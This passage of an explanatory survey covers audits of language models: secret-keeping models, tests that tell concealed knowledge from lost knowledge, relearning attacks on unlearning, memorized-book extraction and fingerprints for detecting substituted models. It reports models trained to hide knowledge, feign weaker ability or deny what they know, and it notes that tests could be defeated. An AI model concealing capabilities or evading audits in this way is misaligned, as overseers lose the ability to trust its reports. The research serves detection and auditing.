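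No internal method was best in every test. Feature descriptions revealed gender but were the least useful for secret words, so an auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which output to trust. The auditor always knew there was a secret, so the study doesn't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

How the researchers planted the secrets also affected the results. In an earlier draft, they trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations. This training left such a strong trace in the hidden states that the internal methods looked unrealistically good on the word models. For the final version, they added ten times as much ordinary conversation.

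In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain language. The trained model named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. It scored 59 on the hidden instruction, up from 52 but still far below the 97 that a text method achieved. The comparison on words is loose, because *Activation Oracles* describes 20 secret-word models and the 4% is an average over three.

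The same paper describes another case in which models could recall facts but not reliably recognize them. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people. The models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but scored close to chance when the same facts appeared as yes-or-no questions.

### Hidden or removed?

A model that hides an answer and one that has lost it can give the same wrong reply. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tried to tell them apart with a method from police work, in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one.

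The model reads a question with four options, and the examiner records the hidden state x at the end of each option. Using questions that the model is known to answer correctly, the examiner computes an average difference:

w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x for the wrong options)

For a new question, the method takes the option with the largest product x · w as the one the model recognizes. In eight models instructed to answer wrongly, it picked the correct option 70–87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer even when they tried, it picked the correct option 28–40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

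The method also worked on a model trained to hide its knowledge, scoring 85% for questions whose answers the model was hiding, compared with 30% for unknown questions. On a model trained to imitate a weaker one, it recovered 63% of the concealed answers. But when Dingeto tested models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, the score fell to about the level for unknown questions.

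Internal access added less than these figures suggest. On a model that needed a password to answer properly, hidden states distinguished answers the model was concealing from answers it didn't know with an AUC of 0.89, while behavioural clues reached 0.85. On another altered model, behavioural clues did slightly better than hidden states, at 0.86 against 0.85. Dingeto also warns that developers could train a model to defeat the test.

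### The retraining test

A model that scores low after unlearning may still have the information in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) used a more demanding test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* The examiner tries to remove a set of facts that are unrelated to each other, then retrains the model on some of them and tests it on the others. Since the retraining text doesn't contain the other facts, recovering them is a sign that they were still in the weights.

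One way to express the result is the share of lost accuracy that returns:

recovery = (accuracy after retraining − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

An even milder form of retraining, which uses none of the removed facts, can reverse unlearning almost completely. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts the hidden states for chosen topics, had lowered a model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training the model on five samples of the material it was supposed to keep raised its accuracy to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the loss.

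Recovery, the accuracy a model gains from retraining, can be misleading when two methods start from different levels. If one model's accuracy on facts left out of the retraining rises from 30% to 60% and another's rises from 45% to 60%, the first gains twice as much, but both end at the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods by final accuracy on those facts, using versions of the models that had forgotten equally much before retraining.

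Little recovery after retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), researchers retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Versions made with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Others regained little because unlearning had damaged their general abilities, and a model that can no longer answer questions will fail the test even if its weights still contain the knowledge.

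Some unlearning seems to remove knowledge more thoroughly. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that retraining a model on part of the removed facts brought back little of the rest. We would expect this if the rest were gone, though longer or different retraining might have recovered more.

### Could retraining teach the answers?

Correct answers after retraining don't show that a model already had the knowledge if retraining can teach it to answer the test questions. Feng and colleagues checked this using TOFU, a collection of facts about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They trained the model on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on other questions. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though it had no stored knowledge of the authors to recover.

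The researchers attribute the gain to accidental regularities in the questions. For example, a model could learn that the correct option tends to be the longest. There are also ten questions for each author, so if some authors appeared in both the training and test questions, one answer might have helped with another.

Teaching can be even easier in image recognition. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers trained without one of ten classes. They recognized none of the missing class's images at first, but 12–54% of them after a relearning procedure. An examiner who saw an unlearned classifier recover to 40% might conclude that it had kept the class, but a classifier that never learned the class can do as well.

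The remedy is to put a never-taught model through the same retraining and subtract its gain:

evidence of retained knowledge = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the never-taught model

*UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with one that was never taught the removed material. On a dataset of celebrity faces, every unlearned model regained more than the never-taught one, but the result differed on other datasets. Such controls are practical for planted facts and small networks. For a large commercial model, though, an exact control would require retraining from scratch without the facts.

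An easier check is to retrain the model on a subject that can't contain the answers. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on either biology or cybersecurity brought back removed knowledge of the other. Biology texts don't teach hacking, so the retraining probably didn't teach the model what it recovered. Retraining might instead have restored the ability to handle multiple-choice questions on risky topics, but training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not have the same effect.

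*BLUR* (2025) seems to conflict with this, since retraining on even barely relevant text raised scores in its tests. But the scores measured how many words the model's answers shared with its answers before unlearning, so retraining could raise them by restoring the old writing style without restoring any facts.

Prompts can also carry information. In one kind of audit, a program searches for a string of about 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can encode about 1,500 bits (100 × log₂ 32,000). Answering 55% of 1,300 four-option questions correctly would take only about 380 bits, not the 1,430 they estimate, because guessing already gets 25% right.

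This calculation shows only that a string could contain the answers. A string found using fewer than ten questions is unlikely to encode the answers to 1,300. However, a string optimized on a copy of a model that had memorized the test raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, so some transfer is possible.

### Different questions, different verdicts

The result of an unlearning audit also depends on whether it tests recognition or recall. Feng and colleagues found that with an optimized string, accuracy nearly returned to its original level when they scored the most probable option letter, but hardly improved when they scored text. An auditor using only letters and one using only text would therefore disagree about whether most of the knowledge was gone.

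Recognition questions are not always more sensitive than recall questions. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearning caused more errors on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. Guessing can't explain this, because it produces the fewest errors on true-or-false questions. Error rates were also much lower on other questions about the removed claims than on the questions used in unlearning.

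Other studies found the same dependence on wording. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) planted facts in models, removed them, and compared the results with a model that had never learned them. Many unlearned models matched that model on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, their average loss on the removed facts was 2.82 nats lower than that model's, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. A model in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) had forgotten facts when tested in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but not when tested in Hindi's own script.

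Prompting alone sometimes fails to recover unlearned knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), rephrased prompts and worked examples did not restore what Yi-6B had lost, but retraining did. By contrast, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that several unlearned models produced removed facts without being given any new information, often more easily when a question required several steps.

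Internal tests can miss stored information too. Dingeto's recognition score fell to its level for unknown questions after RMU, but retraining partly reversed RMU in the Llama models. Dingeto doesn't claim that retraining can't restore the information. The score measures what a simple readout can find while the model runs, whereas retraining tests what a small change to the weights can bring back.

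### A blinded audit of clinical models

None of these studies shows how often an auditor raises a false alarm on a sound model. Liu and Yang (November 2026) measured both misses and false alarms in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using models that predict how stroke patients will fare.

Researchers trained eight models, including two neural networks, on records from a large trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy predicted too low a risk for a group of patients. In another, a known risk factor, such as age, lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. The third had a jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The first and third flaws changed the log-odds by 1, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

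The auditor was GPT-6 Astra. It could run calculations and query a model's predictions but could not see inside the model. Its instructions listed the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted them. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run, such as requiring a reported group to overlap the planted one by at least half. While checking the set-up, they noticed that error messages could reveal the planted layer, and they fixed this before starting.

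Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on models that had one, or 96%, and missed only the smallest reversal. The three runs on a model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, and they then investigated why so many did.

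| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but smaller than the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failures were therefore real but minor features. The clean models are a harder test, and Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on them. An auditor who rejected every model with a reported problem would therefore reject nearly every model, whether or not it was flawed.

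The order of the list was more useful. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models. On clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in only six of 24 runs. Rejecting a model only if its first listed problem passes the check would catch at least 94% of the flawed models and reject 25% of the clean ones. If one model in ten had such a flaw, about 30% of the rejected models would be flawed. These percentages are calculated from the published results, and nobody has tested the rule on new models.

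A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, and all 45 of its reports passed the check. But they knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and the script used the same measures as the check. Astra had to design its own search. Nobody has tested how well Astra would do without being told what kinds of flaw to expect.

### Would seeing the weights help?

Having the weights as well made almost no difference to how accurately Astra described two of the clean neural networks. The same researchers had reached a similar result with simulated patients. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reported that Astra could identify a planted relationship in networks of up to 38,401 weights as well from queries as from the weights, provided it could run calculations. Under that condition, it succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks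 with nothing planted. When it had the weights but couldn't run calculations, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights.

The ability to calculate may matter so much because these networks are easy to explore. They have at most 20 inputs, so an auditor can vary each input and then each pair, of which there are at most 190. By contrast, the weights did help in a study that Liu and Yang cite, where the auditor could make only a few queries and had no calculator.

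Queries are less informative for large language models. Gemma 2 9B has over 200,000 times as many weights as the largest simulated network, and its input can be any text, so nobody can vary the inputs one by one. A language model can also learn to deny what it knows, as the secret-keeping models did, whereas a clinical network returns its prediction for every patient. New prompts recovered nothing from the unlearned Yi-6B, so only an auditor with access to its weights could have found what retraining brought back.

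## Tests for memorized training text and for the identity of a served model

In dozens of lawsuits, authors and publishers accuse AI companies of infringing copyright by training language models on their works. Outsiders rarely see a commercial model's training data, so they have to judge from the model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular book.

Recall and recognition tests can both help detect memorized training text. In a recall test, the examiner gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. In a recognition test, the examiner checks whether the model favours the exact wording over alternatives. Both tests use exact wording because a model can learn the plot of a novel from reviews without being trained on the novel itself.

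### Producing the rest of a passage

A model has memorized a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. The usual test splits a passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The examiner gives the model the prefix, and the passage counts as extractable if greedy decoding produces the exact suffix.

This test can miss a memorized passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. The correct token was the most probable one at each of the first 36 positions of a suffix, but only the second most probable at the 37th, so greedy decoding picked a different token there and never returned to the passage. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had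 a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

They therefore count a passage as extractable if its suffix appears at least once in n samples with a probability of at least p. If r is the chance that one sample contains the exact suffix, the repeated-sampling formula gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − r)

For the Pythia passage, the probability r that one sample produces the suffix is 0.162. Four samples give a 50% chance of seeing the suffix at least once, 17 give 95% and 40 give 99.9%. An examiner who can see the token probabilities can calculate r without drawing any samples.

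The researchers also tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. With greedy decoding, they could extract 1.3% of the emails from a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With unlimited sampling, they would extract 9.04%. Sampling can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under sampling.

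With enough samples, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on emails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 samples and p set at 0.9, they could extract 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the others. The other emails came from a spam-filtering dataset, so the type of email could explain part of the difference.

### How much of a book comes out

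Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, using the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix. They counted a suffix as extracted if r was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding for 50 tokens because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

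The table shows how much of two books lies within suffixes that reach higher values of r. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | r at least 1% | r at least 10% | r at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 91% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25% | 15% | 4% |
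| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter* when given only the book's first few words. Yet only about 0.6% of passages across the collection of pirated books that contained it were extractable from the same model. An average over many books is therefore a poor guide to how much of any one book can be extracted.

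A failed extraction is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data, yet tests extracted hardly any of it. Longer prefixes help, but even with 800 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B could not continue some sections of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which was also in its training data.

A successful extraction is much stronger evidence. The researchers repeated the test with books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. In one of them, no suffix outside the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

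A match between a model's output and a book does not show which source the model learned the text from. The developers of Phi 4 did not train it on whole copyrighted books, yet it could continue a few short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These stretches were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, and the model had probably learned them from other sources.

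### Commercial models and short matches

Commercial models can reproduce long passages too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained thousands of words of *Harry Potter*, nearly word for word, from each of four models that have since been replaced by newer ones. The longest continuous blocks were 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. Grok 3 also produced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 1.3% of the book.

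Even a match of 821 consecutive words is far too long to be a coincidence. Shorter matches are harder to interpret, and they led to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that modified versions of three commercial-scale models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. The researchers gave the models plot summaries of short excerpts and sampled 100 completions for each. They counted a word of the book as reproduced if it fell within any match of at least five words.

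Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that such short matches are not valid evidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries could also reveal part of the answer. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh, so a model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book without having memorized any of it. The study discarded runs of five words copied from the summary, but this would not catch a sentence that rearranges the summary's words.

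Two of the study's own results support the objection. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was 20–51%, although no single completion matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. The same measure gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale* in a comparison that the study describes as near-zero extraction. But the study also found continuous passages of up to about 460 words, which Cooper accepts as real extraction. To find out how much of the 85–90% is real, the researchers would have to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

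### Controls for predictable text

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, build this kind of control into the test. The examiner scores the suspected passage, usually by its probability, and then scores N similar passages that the model can't have seen in training. The p-value is

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

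With 999 controls and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the passage has to score higher than the tenth-highest control.

Controls using unseen text matter most for short passages. OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data for ten tokens, compared with 1.84% of unseen passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore due to the text being predictable.

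Controls also expose methods that can make a model output almost any text. One earlier method searches for a short prompt that produces a given sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorization. On Llama 2 13B, it found short prompts for both a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

For long passages, the controls allow a much lower threshold than 0.1%. With 50-token suffixes from books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, which correspond to an average probability of 29–38% per token. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore count as memorized, though nobody could draw enough samples to see it. Token probabilities can likewise reveal facts that the model knows but would never produce in practice.

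### Picking the original among paraphrases

Some recognition tests need no token probabilities. In *DE-COP* (Duarte and colleagues, 2024), the examiner shows the model a passage from a book alongside paraphrases and asks which one is the original. The method assumes that a model will pick out the exact wording more often if it saw that wording in training.

*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure in more detail. Another language model, Claude 2, writes three paraphrases of each passage. The examiner then asks the model being tested to pick the original from the four versions, once for each of the 24 possible orders, and records how often it does. Using every order prevents a preference for one position from raising the score.

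The examiner needs only the model's choice, so the method also works on commercial models. The original tests included ChatGPT. All four model families in the study appeared to have learned from copyrighted books. Human participants did poorly on the same task, which Duarte and colleagues take as evidence that only training on the books can explain the models' accuracy.

That conclusion is too strong, because a language model may be better than people at detecting another model's style and could find the original by ruling out the paraphrases. Some of the paraphrases were also defective. According to *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), the datasets contained error messages and half-finished sentences, and the paraphrases ranged from 20% to 250% of the original's length.

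Books published after the model's training are a better control than human participants. If a model picks the original passage 60% of the time for an older book and 45% of the time for comparable new ones, the relevant difference is 15 percentage points, rather than the 35 points between 60% and random guessing. A clear difference is evidence that the wording was in the training data, but not that the model could reproduce it. A score no higher than for new books doesn't show that the older book was absent. The book may have appeared too few times in training for the model to distinguish its wording from a close paraphrase, or the model's token probabilities may contain evidence of the book that its multiple-choice answers don't.

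### Membership inference

Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. A simple version uses the text's loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the examiner classifies a text as a member if its loss is below a threshold. However, a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, as with a standard legal notice.

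To measure how well such a test works, researchers need texts they know were in the training data and texts they know were not. Texts published after the training data ended are a convenient source for the second group, but they mention new people, products and events, which makes them harder to predict. A test may then appear to detect whether a text was in the training data when it only detects the text's date. A difference in style between the two groups, such as edited books in one and forum posts in the other, can have the same effect.

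The cleanest control is to split similar texts at random and train the model on only one half. Outsiders can do this with their own small models but not with a commercial one. They can instead match the suspected training texts and the comparison texts by source, format and length, and repeat the measurements with another model that was trained on neither group.

Suppose the average loss is 2.40 for the older texts and 2.60 for the newer ones. If the other model's loss is 0.15 higher on the newer texts, only 0.05 of the 0.20 gap is evidence of membership. This correction assumes that the date affects both models equally. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues suggest Wikipedia entries from before and after the training cutoff as an example of matched texts. These entries still differ in date, and the researchers acknowledge that matching can only be a best effort.

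With good controls, a low loss is evidence that the text, or a near copy, was in the training data. The false-alarm rate applies to each text separately, so a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms among 10,000 unseen passages. A high loss doesn't rule out that the model was trained on the text, because a model may retain little of a text it saw once. Loss-based tests can't be run on GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's interface, which does not provide token probabilities.

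### Checking that the model is the same one

These results, like any measurement of stored facts, apply only to the model the examiner tested. A developer can change a model without changing its name, and a company that resells access to other developers' models can save money by secretly serving a cheaper model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's factual answers as a fingerprint to detect such substitutions. Common facts help little because most models know them, and on very obscure ones a model may give a different answer each time. The most useful questions are in between, where one model keeps giving the same answer and other models often give a different one. The answer doesn't have to be correct, since a repeated mistake can also identify a model. In a test of four models, each repeated its own answers to such questions 84–93% of the time, while the others gave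 those answers 44–79% of the time.

The audit has four steps:

1. Ask the official model for little-known numerical facts in fields such as chemistry, astronomy and programming.
2. Turn each fact into a question, ask it several times under different settings, and keep it only if the answers agree. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gave 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.
3. Ask the official model the remaining questions again and count how often it departs from its earlier answers.
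4. Ask the reseller's model the same questions and count its departures from the official answers.

Each kind of fact has its own tolerance. Boiling points may differ by up to 3 °C, but the number of chromosomes in a species must match exactly.

The third step is necessary because even the official model is not perfectly consistent. GPT-5.4 changed its answer to about five of 317 questions, or 1.6%. Its true rate could be higher, so the auditor uses a 99% upper confidence limit, p₀, which is about 4.1% here. The reseller's model fails if

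P(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

Here n is the number of valid answers, and k is the number of those that differ from the official ones. With 317 valid answers, the model fails if at least 20 (6.3%) differ.

### How well the fingerprint works

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercially available models against each other. They detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. The test raised no false alarms in 16 controls, where the model was genuine, but this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17% at 95% confidence. The researchers later ran 28 more controls, including one on GPT-6 Astra, and again had no false alarms. If all 44 are independent, the limit falls to about 7%. An audit of Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions.

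On six resale platforms, seven of 28 models failed the test, and six of those seven were supposed to be Claude models. Two of the failures were close to the threshold, with 8.2% and 9.0% of answers differing, so they are weak evidence of substitution. On another platform, 44% and 48% of answers differed for the two Claude models, which chance can't explain. But the test can't show whether the cause was a different model, hidden instructions or some other change to the service.

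Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. When the replacement was more expensive than the claimed model, the test missed 13 of 85 substitutions. GPT-4.1 nano was the claimed model in ten of these. A stronger model gets many of the same facts right as a weaker one, so it can often pass as the weaker one. The test also passed nine model versions with reduced numerical precision, which providers may use to save money, although a more sensitive comparison found differences in four of them.

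A reseller could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations based on stored answers, two rounds of questions detected this 95% of the time once the cheaper model handled 15–34% of requests. A substitute closer in quality to the claimed model had to handle 22–55% of requests to be detected as often. A reseller that recognized the test questions could send just those to the genuine model, so auditors can generate new questions and vary their wording.

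False alarms have several possible causes. An instruction to give approximate answers changed 20% of the genuine Kimi K2's answers and made it fail the test. The official model may also have changed since the auditor prepared the questions. Ten of 11 models still matched their original answers after about six months, but GLM-5's rate of different answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. The binomial calculation treats the answers as independent, but the auditor sends up to ten questions in each request, so one disturbance could affect several answers.

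An examiner could record such a fingerprint when testing a model's knowledge, then check it again before relying on the old results. A mismatch would be a reason to repeat the test. Even if the fingerprint matched, some facts might be missing, because a developer could remove a narrow topic without affecting a few hundred answers about boiling points and chromosomes.

Other methods require the provider's cooperation. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider proves cryptographically, for a small random sample of requests, that its responses are close enough to what the claimed model would compute. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a trusted auditor prepares a secret pattern of word choices for each model's reasoning summaries and later checks for it. However, a genuine summary does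 not prove that the answer came from the same model.
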